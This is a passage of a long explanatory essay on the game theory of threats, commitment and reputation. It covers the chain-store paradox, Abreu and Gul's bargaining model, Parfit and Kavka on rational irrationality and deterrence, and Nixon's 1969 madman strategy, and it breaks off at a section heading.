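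Assurance was also a problem in the Cuban missile crisis. Dixit and colleagues point out that a threatener must be able to "go into reverse" quickly if its opponent complies. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, had sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turnaround points without Kennedy's permission, and he still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had backed down. Officers like LeMay made it easier to believe that defiance would end in war. But if the Soviets had concluded that Kennedy couldn't restrain him even after a settlement, they would have had nothing to gain by settling.

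An RJISSF policy roundtable observes that brinkmanship theory assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, and that historians have doubted that statesmen lose control of events so easily. If wars nearly always come from deliberate decisions, a well-informed target will put *p* close to zero and the threat will fail. The submarine incident is evidence against dismissing the risk of inadvertent war, though it did not lead to war.

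### An unpredictable person

Schelling thought it was usually a mistake for a leader simply to be hard to read. A leader who says that he *may* retaliate has admitted that he may not, and that the choice is still his. The opponent will then consider what he would prefer when the time comes, and will probably conclude that he would rather avoid a war. In Schelling's view, keeping the enemy guessing makes sense when the outcome depends on events that nobody fully controls, but not when the enemy is guessing only about the threatener's motives.

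Choice and chance may not be so sharply separate, however. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* argues that emotions can bring chance into a crisis even when the leader keeps the power to decide. He may not be able to predict what he will do when frightened or humiliated.

It would be a poor substitute in one respect, because the owner of the box can tell his opponent the odds and exactly what will stop the wheel, while the target of a moody leader has to guess both. Suppose the target can't tell which of the three threateners in the table it faces. It should comply only if it thinks there is more than a 29 percent chance that he is the one who is wild only when refused, however it divides the remaining probability between the other two. Frightening stories about him won't raise its estimate of that chance if they suggest that he lashes out at everybody.

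McManus distinguishes leaders whom opponents think extreme on particular issues from leaders whom they think extreme about everything. She expects leaders to do best when they seem extreme on one issue and are bargaining over it. Her example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when his opponents at first believed that his fierce commitment was to uniting Germans. The assurance condition suggests one reason for her ranking, since a fanatic with a single demand might be satisfied once it is met. Opponents have less reason to expect this of a leader with a general reputation for madness, and McManus has found statistical evidence that such a reputation makes deterrence more likely to fail.

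### Keeping a secret

Some of the appeal of unpredictability comes from games of pure conflict, where being predictable is a handicap. If a footballer always shoots his penalties to the same side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, so the footballer does better to choose sides at random. The danger of being outguessed would be greater for an AI agent whose opponents could simulate it.

The penalty taker can let the keeper know that he shoots left half the time, as long as he hides where this shot is going. His odds aren't meant to change what the keeper wants, whereas the roulette box's odds are meant only to change the target's behaviour. A target that doesn't know about them has no reason to comply. The same conflict can involve both kinds of randomness. Schelling wrote that a country in a limited war may vary its air raids at random so that the enemy can't prepare for them, while making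 sure the enemy understands which limits the country means to observe.

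## How does a sane bargainer profit from being mistaken for an unreasonable one?

A bargainer who has made no commitment and controls no dangerous machine may still get his way if others suspect that he never gives in. Game theorists call someone who really never gives in an obstinate type. He holds to one demand, or always fights, whatever the consequences. A sane player can imitate him, and nobody can tell the two apart until the sane one backs down.

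Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs about his unknown characteristics that others use to predict what he will do. In the models, people revise these beliefs by Bayes' rule. After a player fights, the probability that he is obstinate is the chance that he is obstinate and fights, divided by the total chance that he fights. Suppose one player in ten is obstinate and always fights, and a third of the sane players fight too. Then four in ten fight, and one of those four is obstinate, so a fight raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent. If every sane player fought, the probability would stay at 10 percent after a fight.

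### The chain-store paradox

Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. Each town has one possible competitor, and the competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop. In one version of the game in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a competitor who stays out gets 0, and the store keeps a profitable monopoly. If the competitor enters and the store shares the market, the competitor gets 0.5 and the store gets 0. If the store starts a price war instead, the competitor loses 0.5 and the store loses 1.

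Selten showed that the store can't scare off later competitors by fighting the first few if everyone knows it to be rational. In the last town there is nobody left to scare, so the store will share the market and the competitor will enter. In the town before that, a fight can't change what happens in the last one, so the store will share there too, and so on back to the first town. As Milgrom and Roberts point out, even if the store had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still be certain that it wouldn't fight again.

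Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. Suppose the competitors put it at 10 percent. If the store shares a market even once, it proves that it is sane, and every later competitor will enter. With many towns still to come, a sane store would rather lose 1 in a price war than reveal that it is sane. The competitors know this and stay out, so the store doesn't have to fight. When only three towns are left, the next competitor enters, because a sane store would now fight only a third of the time, which makes the total chance of a fight 40 percent. If the store does fight, the probability that it enjoys fighting rises to 25 percent, as in the calculation above, and the following competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out.

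Even if the initial doubt is one in a thousand, competitors stay out while more than ten towns remain, so a store with a hundred branches would keep about ninety of its monopolies.

In Milgrom and Roberts's version, the store always loses money by fighting, but competitors suspect it might be following a fixed rule, such as "always fight". They mention some possible real cases, including shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, and the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble took Folger's coffee into markets where Maxwell House was selling. They admit that it is hard to establish whether the shipping companies meant to deter later entrants.

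Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the store can deter competitors who all know it is sane, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The store may then fight any one of them to impress the rest, so each has as much reason to stay out as before.

### How many opponents will resist?

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom cares only about his own round. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that this player is the type who always takes the action he would most like to commit to. Then in every Nash equilibrium, a sane player who is patient enough gets almost as much as if he could commit to that action.

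The proof in Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation* (2016), counts how often opponents can be surprised. Suppose A plays the 100-point game against a hundred opponents in turn, and they start with a 1 percent suspicion that A is always firm. An opponent will hold out only if it thinks A is no more than 60 percent likely to be firm in that round. If A is firm anyway, Bayes' rule divides the probability that A is always firm by the opponent's estimate for that round, so the probability grows by at least two-thirds. Nine such rounds would raise it from 1 percent to 99 percent. A tenth would take it past 100 percent, which is impossible, so at most nine opponents can hold out. At worst, a sane A who is always firm gets nothing in nine rounds and 80 points in each of the other 91, an average of nearly 73 points a round.

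The opponents' short horizons matter a great deal. An opponent who expected to face A a hundred times might be willing to lose far more than nine rounds to find out whether A was bluffing, or to build a reputation of his own.

### When both sides may be obstinate

Kreps and Wilson also studied a store that repeatedly faces the same competitor, with each unsure whether the other is tough. The result is like a game of chicken, in which each side, if sane, usually holds out for another round but occasionally gives in. Both may lose money in the meantime. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) developed a theory of bargaining from this kind of contest.

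A and B have a pie worth 1 to divide. A demands a share *a*₁ and B a share *a*₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. Either player can end the dispute at any moment by accepting what the other's demand leaves over. But A is obstinate with probability *z*₁ and B with probability *z*₂, and an obstinate player never concedes. A deal loses value to both players the longer it is delayed. With an impatience of *r* = 0.1 per month, it loses about a tenth of its value each month.

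Two sane players have trouble meeting in the middle because whoever proposes a compromise reveals that he is sane, and the other then has every reason to go on acting obstinate. Abreu and Gul show that when players can make offers often, the first to reveal his sanity accepts the other's demand almost at once. Each player is therefore effectively choosing between waiting and conceding.

A sane A will mix the two only if they are equally good. Waiting postpones the 1 − *a*₂ that A could have had by conceding, which costs A *r*₁(1 − *a*₂) per month. If B concedes in the meantime, A gets *a*₁ instead, a gain of *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. The cost and the expected gain balance when B concedes at the rate

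*r*₁(1 − *a*₂) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1).

In the same way, A has to concede at the rate *r*₂(1 − *a*₁) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) to keep B undecided. Each player's rate depends on the *other* player's impatience. If both demand 0.6 and have an impatience of 0.1, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2, which gives each about an 18 percent chance of conceding within a month.

Since only sane players concede, anyone who keeps holding out looks more and more obstinate. At a concession rate of 0.2 a month, the probability that a player who hasn't conceded is obstinate grows by about 22 percent a month. If it starts at *z*, it reaches 1 after −ln(*z*)/0.2 months, which is 11.5 months when *z* is 0.1 and 23 months when *z* is 0.01.

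In equilibrium, however, both players must become certain at the same time that the other is unreasonable. Suppose B became certain about A first. A sane B would then have no reason to wait and would give in at once. But a sane A would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would break the steady rate of concession on which A's reputation depended. The player whose reputation would take longer to build therefore has to give way at the start with some probability. If he doesn't give way, his reputation jumps far enough for both players to reach certainty together.

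Suppose the initial probability of being unreasonable is *z*₁ = 0.1 for A and *z*₂ = 0.01 for B. If B doesn't concede at once, its probability must jump from 0.01 to 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is 0.01 divided by the chance that B doesn't concede at once, so that chance must be 0.1, and B concedes at once with probability 0.9. A one-in-ten suspicion therefore gets a sane A an average of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, almost all of the 0.6 it demanded. A sane B gets 0.40 on average, the same as if it had accepted A's demand.

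Now let both probabilities be 0.01. Because the players are equally likely to be obstinate, neither gives way at the start. A sane player is still willing to concede immediately, which yields 0.40, so each can expect 0.40. Together they lose a fifth of the pie. Nearly all of this loss comes from delay, which averages about two and a half months. Talks fail permanently only if both players are obstinate, which has a chance of one in 10,000. Two sides that race to commit themselves risk the same deadlock. Both players would be better off if they could stop pretending together and take 0.50 each, but whoever stopped first would get 0.40 and leave the other with 0.60.

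The loss is the same whether both probabilities are one in ten or one in a million, as long as they are equal and the demands stay the same. A player benefits from a reputation for being unreasonable when it is stronger than the other player's.

There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) reports that laboratory subjects imitate obstinate types. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) cites data from eBay's Best Offer system, where only about a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement and many ended without a deal. The eBay figures fit the theory, but they could also arise because buyers and sellers haggle when they don't know each other's limits.

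### Patience and moderation

The table below changes one parameter at a time, using the formulas in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin 2006), lecture notes on Abreu and Gul's model. Except as noted in the first column, both players demand 0.6, have an impatience of 0.1 and are obstinate with probability 0.01.

| Change | Chance that B gives way at once | A's payoff | B's payoff | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
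| None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A is obstinate with probability 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| B's impatience is 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A demands only 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Doubling B's impatience helps A exactly as much as making A ten times as likely to be obstinate. A more impatient B will wait only if A concedes at a faster rate. The faster A is expected to concede, the stronger the evidence that it never will if it hasn't yet done so.

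The last row shows that a modest demand can bring a better deal than a tougher one. A raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.46 by asking for 0.55 instead of 0.60. B gives up less by conceding to a modest demand, so B loses more by waiting, and again A's reputation grows faster. The effect gets stronger as obstinacy becomes less likely. If each side had a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, B would give way at once 79 percent of the time.

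A player may be able to choose among several demands, each of which some obstinate type would make. The more often sane players make a particular demand, the less it suggests obstinacy, so imitating that type becomes less useful. Abreu and Gul show that if both sides have a wide enough range of obstinate types, delay vanishes as the probability of obstinacy goes to zero, and the players' shares depend only on their patience. Two equally patient players each get half, while a player who is half as impatient as the other gets two-thirds. Wasteful standoffs occur when obstinacy is reasonably likely, or when neither side has a more modest demand it could credibly stick to.

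### Wars between sane leaders

In the chain-store game, fighting a price war in one town helps the store in the next town. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, study leaders who are concerned only with the current dispute, and find that pretending to be crazy often gains them nothing.

In the simplest example, country A either attacks country B or keeps the peace. If A attacks, B can surrender, which is worth 1 to B, or retaliate. If B retaliates, a sane A agrees to an armistice, which is worth 1.1 to B, while a crazy A starts a total war, which is worth 0 to B. If B knew that A was sane, it would retaliate against an attack, so A would not attack, because it prefers peace to an armistice.

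Suppose instead that B sees a 1 percent chance that A is crazy and always attacks. If a sane A never attacked, B would take any attack as proof that A is crazy and surrender, so a sane A would gain by attacking. But a sane A can't always attack either, because B would learn nothing from the attack and would retaliate. A sane A therefore attacks about 10 percent of the time. An attack then raises B's estimate that A is crazy to 9 percent, which makes B indifferent between surrendering and retaliating, and B retaliates 91 percent of the time. The chance of war is about 10 percent, ten times the chance that A is crazy, and A is sane in about nine of every ten wars.

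That tenfold increase depends on B having little to gain by fighting back. If the armistice were worth 2 to B instead of 1.1, the chance of war under the same formulas would be only 1 percent.

A sane A gains nothing from this, because on average it does as well by attacking as by keeping the peace. The full model, in which either leader may be crazy, gives a similar result when both are very probably sane. Each leader has a reason to act crazy to get a better settlement, and a reason to be aggressive so that the other won't try the same trick too often. Together, these motives cancel out the gains. A leader would do better if he could promise to pretend less often, but nobody would believe him. A leader does gain from acting crazy when others already think he is fairly likely to be crazy, unless his opponent is also likely to be crazy. In that case, he may not risk it at all.

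The other side must also prefer meeting the crazy leader's demand to fighting over it. Otherwise the other side never gives in, and a sane leader gains nothing by making the same demand.

### One reputation, several disputes

Schelling's union gained strength from having its reputation at stake with many employers. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, having a reputation at stake with more than one opponent is less favourable. C bargains with two opponents at once, everyone can see any concession, and C is either obstinate in both disputes or sane in both. If C gives in to one opponent, the other learns that C is sane, and C has to give in there as well.

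They find that C never does better than it would in two separate, private disputes, and sometimes does worse. Linking the disputes makes no difference if C is at least as likely to be obstinate as either opponent. It hurts C when one opponent is stronger than C and the other is weaker. Suppose every demand is for 60 percent, and the chances of being obstinate are 0.1 for the strong opponent, 0.05 for C and 0.01 for the weak one. In separate disputes, the weak opponent would give way to C at once 80 percent of the time. If the disputes are linked, and the one with the strong opponent is worth three times as much as the other, the weak opponent never gives way at once, and C gives way to both at the start 11 percent of the time.

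This is because waiting now delays two settlements, so C loses more by it. C will wait only if the weak opponent concedes at a higher rate than before. But when someone who is expected to concede quickly holds out, his reputation also rises quickly, so he no longer needs to give way at the start to catch up. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this could explain why small creditors who refuse to join a government's debt settlement sometimes get very good terms, but the paper does not test the idea. Schelling's union may still have been right, since the employers it faced had no comparable reputation to risk.

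A reputation is also useless against someone who can't remember how it was earned. *Conditional Recall* (2025) applies Abreu and Gul's model to a carpet seller who asks $10,000 for a rug that the buyer values at only $2,000. The seller profits by holding out because the buyer gradually comes to believe that the price will never drop, which doesn't happen if the buyer forgets how long the seller has held out. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies real mental lapses and finds that, much like pretended obstinacy, they bring bargaining power but reduce efficiency.

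### Where does the belief come from?

Each of these models assumes someone suspects that a player might be obstinate, and the results depend heavily on exactly what he suspects. The chain store benefits because competitors think it might always fight. If they suspected only that it might always share, a sane store would gain nothing even by imitating that type perfectly. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get any result he liked by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and they admitted that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this."

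Abreu and Gul's result about patience reduces the problem, because in the limit it no longer matters which types are more common. But the result assumes that obstinate players never accept less than they demand. Abreu and Gul give the example of a type who demands a certain share but would secretly settle for four-fifths of it. His opponent might then test him with a lower offer, and the outcome could depend on who makes offers and when.

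Milgrom and Roberts thought it reasonable to assume that a bargainer might be an unreasonable type because people are never quite sure they have understood their opponent. Acharya and Grillo cite research on real behaviour by Weisiger, on the belief that some leaders are by disposition unable to commit themselves to peace, and by Bénabou and Tirole, on how pride, dignity and wishful thinking make people intransigent in bargaining. Other theorists have tried to explain the types within the model, as in *A Behavioral Model of Bargaining with Endogenous Types*, or by asking which would survive natural selection, as in *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*.

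Abreu and Gul's model helps explain how obstinate players survive, because they do almost as well in it as sane ones. An obstinate player does worse than a sane one only when his opponent is also obstinate. In the example where A is obstinate with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.01, a sane A gets 0.580 on average and an obstinate A gets 0.579. If working out when to concede took any effort, the obstinate player might do better. His advantage would shrink as obstinate players became more common, since they would meet each other more often and never agree.

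## Can it be rational to make oneself irrational?

A sane bargainer who pretends to be unreasonable may accidentally reveal that he is sane. He could avoid this by actually becoming unreasonable, if he had the means. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example that he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery".

A robber breaks into a man's house, hears him calling the police and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police will take fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family anyway, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

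The man has read *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he drinks a drug he has at hand that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he cries, "This is agony. So please go on." No threat can now make him open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he seems too crazy to write down a number plate, so the robber can only flee. The man might hurt his children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, and the risk is much smaller than the one he faced before.

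Parfit concluded that it is rational to take the drug, and that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He called this "rational irrationality". The man can't avoid acting irrationally, since it would also be irrational not to take the drug. Parfit used the case to reject the general claim that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. The man would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but it is still crazy to beg someone to shoot one's children.

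As Parfit (2001) recounts in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher David Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is rational, because it convinces the robber and so serves the man's interests. Parfit therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man drink the drug and already knows what it does. Nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. By Gauthier's standard these acts are still rational, because they come from a state that is good for the man to be in. If so, it is hard to think of anything a person could do in a useful state of madness that would count as irrational.

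### Intending to retaliate

Gauthier had already defended this standard in a debate about nuclear deterrence. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff, so the nation has to intend to retaliate. But if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

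Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nation would lose 100 in an attack, and that retaliating would add 10 to the loss and achieve nothing. If the nation does not intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 50 percent, so the expected loss is 50. If it does intend to, the chance is 1 percent and the expected loss is 0.01 × 110, or 1.1. The nation should therefore form the intention if it can. But once an attack has happened, retaliating only increases the loss from 100 to 110.

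Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This sounds absurd, because people usually judge an intention by the act intended. Most intentions matter only because they lead to acts. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the threatened act never happens. Someone can want to have such an intention without wanting to retaliate.

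But wanting an intention may not be enough to produce it. Kavka later illustrated this with his "toxin puzzle", which Gauthier (1994) retells in *Assure and Threaten*. A wealthy scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning. He is very good at detecting insincerity. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day. By morning, you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. If you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

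Kavka thought a rational and morally good person would have the same trouble intending to retaliate. Such a person could vow to do it, but would have to change his character to form the intention, because he would still believe he had conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Strategists had suggested making threats credible by giving control of the retaliation to a machine, or to people known to want revenge. Kavka pointed out that the person could instead give control to a changed future self. He might put himself through a re-education programme until he cared more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka accepted the startling implication that a good person should sometimes try to corrupt himself.

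### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

In a 1984 article, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality", Gauthier argued that no such corruption is necessary. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out his reasoning as follows. A rational person can't intend to do something irrational. Forming the deterrent intention is rational because it best serves the person's aims, so retaliating must be rational too. On this view, people should choose dispositions by their expected results and then act on those dispositions. The nation in the example already allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail when it worked out the figure of 1.1, so if it reconsiders after an attack, it counts that possibility twice.

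MacIntosh describes an objection by Mark Vorobej that accepts much of this but reaches the opposite conclusion. Before an attack, a retaliatory disposition is best, but afterwards there is nothing left to deter, and a peaceful one is best. If rational people act on whichever disposition is best at the time, they will not retaliate after an attack. They can foresee this, so they can't sincerely intend to retaliate in the first place. Gauthier could answer that it is better to be someone who sticks to his old dispositions, but that too is true only before the attack.

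In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, David Lewis (1984) denied that if someone should intend to retaliate, they should also retaliate. Gauthier had argued that someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis saw no inconsistency, because "To form an intention today is one thing" and retaliating tomorrow is another. He held that a person should form the intention but not act on it, even though forming it may sadly cause them to retaliate. Parfit added that a deterrent policy, strictly speaking, requires only the intention, and that retaliation is an unwelcome side effect if the policy fails.

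Lewis sided with Kavka. All three philosophers thought it could be right to form the intention to retaliate, but only Gauthier thought it would then be right to carry it out. If Gauthier was right, a nation known to be perfectly rational could deter attacks simply by deciding to retaliate. If Kavka was right, an opponent would have good reason to doubt that nation's threat, and the nation would need a machine, a vengeful officer or a change of character to make it credible. Vorobej's objection seems to challenge Gauthier using his own assumptions, and within ten years Gauthier had abandoned much of his position.

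### Gauthier changes his mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier considers two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One plans to stop helping because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone if he has to. The other threatens to let it fall into disrepair. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to each farmer and costs 6 to maintain. The threatener gets 7 if they share the work, 4 if he does it all and 0 if nobody does it. If his threat fails and he carries it out, he gets 0 instead of the 4 he would have had if he had never made it.

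Gauthier now thought that a person has reason to stick to a plan only if he will be better off than if he had never made any such plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness, but carrying out a single failed threat normally doesn't.

A general policy of making threats can pass the test, however. A company that always retaliates against price-cutters may gain more from the rivals it scares off than it loses by fighting the others. If the farmer's policy had gained him 3 points in each of three earlier disputes, he could give up 4 points now and still be ahead. But no ordinary series of successes could make up for a nuclear war, so this reasoning can't justify the nuclear threats that had started the argument. Gauthier called such threats "apocalyptic" and concluded that a rational person can't sincerely make them.

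Parfit objected to a closely related version of this view. He imagined being stuck on a desert island with someone who makes threats, and training himself to ignore them all. This disposition once saved his life, but now his companion threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view he should refuse and die, because the disposition has done him more good than harm overall. Parfit asked why a past benefit should give him any reason to die now. The objection has less force against the company, which may have future rivals to deter. But if it has no future rivals, by Gauthier's test it should still fight, and it is hard to see what it would gain by doing so.

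Lewis doubted that the paradox applied to real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left or how many missiles the enemy had yet to fire, so he could never be sure that a counterattack was useless. Lewis thought that intending to launch only a justified counterattack would be frightening enough to deter the Soviet Union, so nobody had to become willing to launch an unjustified one. Kavka, too, had expected few real situations to meet all his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

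### Anger as a guarantee

Few people can change their character before a negotiation, but many already have a temper. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued that emotions can make people carry out threats and promises when the time comes, even if they would otherwise have no reason to. The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

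In one of Frank's examples, a thief covets a briefcase worth $200. If he steals it, the owner can go to court, get it back and have the thief sent to jail, but the owner would lose $300 in earnings. An owner who cares only about money will let the matter drop, and a thief who knows this can steal from him safely. But an owner angry enough to value revenge at more than $100 would go to court. A thief who knows this will leave the briefcase alone, so the owner keeps it and never has to give up the $300.

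Anger suits deterrence because it is usually a response to something the other person did, so people can avoid it by behaving well. It also avoids Kavka's problem, since a person can get angry without having to talk himself into an intention he thinks foolish.

If anger simply gives him a desire for revenge, he isn't irrational in the game theorist's sense when he goes to court. Lewis considered a similar argument about deterrence, that a person might have to give himself a desire to retaliate in order to intend to, and that acting on this desire would then be rational. He replied that it would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with all the others. MacIntosh went further, arguing that a person is rationally required to adopt different preferences when they would serve him better, which makes retaliation an ordinary rational choice.

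The thief also has to know about the owner's temper. Frank argued that strong feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. If they were easy to fake, calm people would scowl too, and scowling would no longer deter anyone. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces how this theory grew out of the game theory of credible threats, drew on evolutionary biology and is now studied in psychological experiments.

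### Would evolution produce payoff maximisers?

Anger is one of many dispositions that can benefit a player. In 2007, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel studied players whose aims differ from their actual payoffs, perhaps because they are spiteful or overconfident. They proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of such distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player if others can see it.

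Suppose two fishermen, A and B, sell their fish in the same market. If A catches *x* tonnes and B catches *y*, each tonne sells for 12 − *x* − *y*, and fishing costs nothing. If both care only about income, each catches 4 tonnes and earns 16. Now suppose A enjoys fishing and behaves as if every tonne were worth an extra 0.3 to him. B knows this. In the new equilibrium A catches 4.2 tonnes, B cuts back to 3.9, and A's income rises to 16.38.

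If B had still caught 4 tonnes, A would have lost 0.04 by catching 4.2. The loss is tiny because A was already at his best catch, and a small move away from it reduces his profit very little. But B's smaller catch raises the price of all A's fish, which is worth 0.42 to him. If A's taste for fishing were half as strong, the loss would be only a quarter as large, while the benefit from B's reduction would fall by only about half. For a small enough distortion, the benefit is therefore greater than the loss. The argument fails in exceptional games, such as those in which the opponent doesn't react.

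In some games, such as the price competition described earlier, a visible distortion can help a player by making him milder rather than more aggressive. The theorem does not imply that everyone gains. If both fishermen developed a taste for fishing, and it grew until neither could gain by changing his own, each would value a tonne at 2.4 more than its price. Each would earn 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had the taste. Heifetz and his colleagues showed that when players with higher payoffs multiply faster, the population will not converge on people who simply maximise their payoffs.

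This advantage depends on B knowing about A's taste. If B assumes A is an ordinary fisherman, B will go on catching 4 tonnes. A will catch 4.15 and earn 15.98, slightly less than if he cared only about income. Other theorists, including Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, found that when nobody can observe preferences, evolution leads people to behave as if they were maximising their actual payoffs.

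Heifetz and his colleagues also showed that payoff maximisers do not necessarily prevail when preferences are only partly visible. In the fishing example, suppose that B sometimes notices A's taste and otherwise assumes he has none, and that A knows whether B has noticed. A gains on average if B notices more than about 6 percent of the time.

The models also limit players to certain strategies, a restriction that *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, criticises as artificial in models of this kind. B, for instance, cuts back because he always makes the best reply to what he expects A to catch. If B instead always caught 4 tonnes, whatever A enjoyed, A's taste for fishing would only lose A money.

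## Have leaders who seemed mad won more concessions?

A national leader who wants to seem mad has to convince a foreign government, usually through diplomats and spies. The best-documented attempt is Nixon's in 1969, his first year as president. He tried to frighten North Vietnam and the Soviet Union into settling the Vietnam War on his terms, but he ended the year without the concessions he wanted.

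### Nixon's theory

The name "madman theory" comes from a 1978 memoir by H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. In the passage McManus quotes, Nixon tells Haldeman he wants the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". Aides would let slip that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would be in Paris within two days "begging for peace".

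Haldeman was writing years after the conversation, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later contradicted him. In *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, Suri recalls that Kissinger, at a lunch more than 35 years after the events, denied that any madman theory had been in operation. But Burr and Kimball (2015), historians who got many of the relevant documents declassified, published a Pentagon official's notes of a 1972 conversation with Kissinger. In that conversation, Kissinger explained that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy and might go much further.

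Nixon thought he had already seen a nuclear threat work. He had been vice-president under Dwight Eisenhower, who believed he had helped end the Korean War in 1953 by sending China a nuclear warning through the Indian prime minister. When Eisenhower told this story to President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, a State Department official searched the files and found no warning that specific. Eisenhower's secretary of state, according to his notes, had told the Indians only that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser" military effort if the talks failed. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong, so the one success Nixon was relying on may never have happened.

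### A deadline and a plan

Nixon wanted North Vietnam and the United States to withdraw their troops from South Vietnam at the same time. He believed that the Soviet Union, which he said supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons, could make the North agree. In March 1969 a White House paper recommended making the Soviets worry that the Americans were "losing our patience and may get out of control".

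The first threats were feints. The military's Joint Staff drew up a list of real or pretended operations, including a visit to the Far East by experts in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, passed the list on but wrote that he was more impressed by its disadvantages. That spring, navy pilots began practising mine-laying in the Philippines so that Hanoi would expect an attack on Haiphong, its main port. The navy shipped 1,000 mines to the base there. The exercise alarmed two Senate investigators who came across it, but Hanoi made no concessions.

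In July Nixon added a deadline. He asked a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, to tell Hanoi that without a solution by 1 November, Nixon would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". In August he told the president of Romania, who had his own contacts in Hanoi, "I don't make idle threats." *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes a prearranged call in late September, when Nixon telephoned Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the "train had just left the station".

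The planned attack was code-named Duck Hook. The navy's first version, a 50-page document dated 20 July, covered only the mining of Haiphong. By early October White House aides had added the bombing of cities and industry. A planning paper of 13 September listed two nuclear options: a "clean" strike, presumably with little fallout, on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos, and a strike on two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this may have been the only time Nixon's planners put nuclear options on paper.

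Nixon called the attack off in October. Opponents of the war had arranged huge demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November, and he feared that bombing between the two would produce "horrible results" at home. Laird was also arguing against a parallel plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. He warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and cited the CIA's view that North Vietnam could get by on reserves and overland imports.

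Nixon had considered striking before the first demonstration instead. Kissinger said it could be done but would "look as if we tricked them". He had a point, since an early attack would have left Hanoi with no assurance.

Nixon, who supposedly might do anything, changed his mind after considering the number of aircraft and protesters. Hanoi would have predicted his decision correctly if it had assumed he was rational.

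### The October alert

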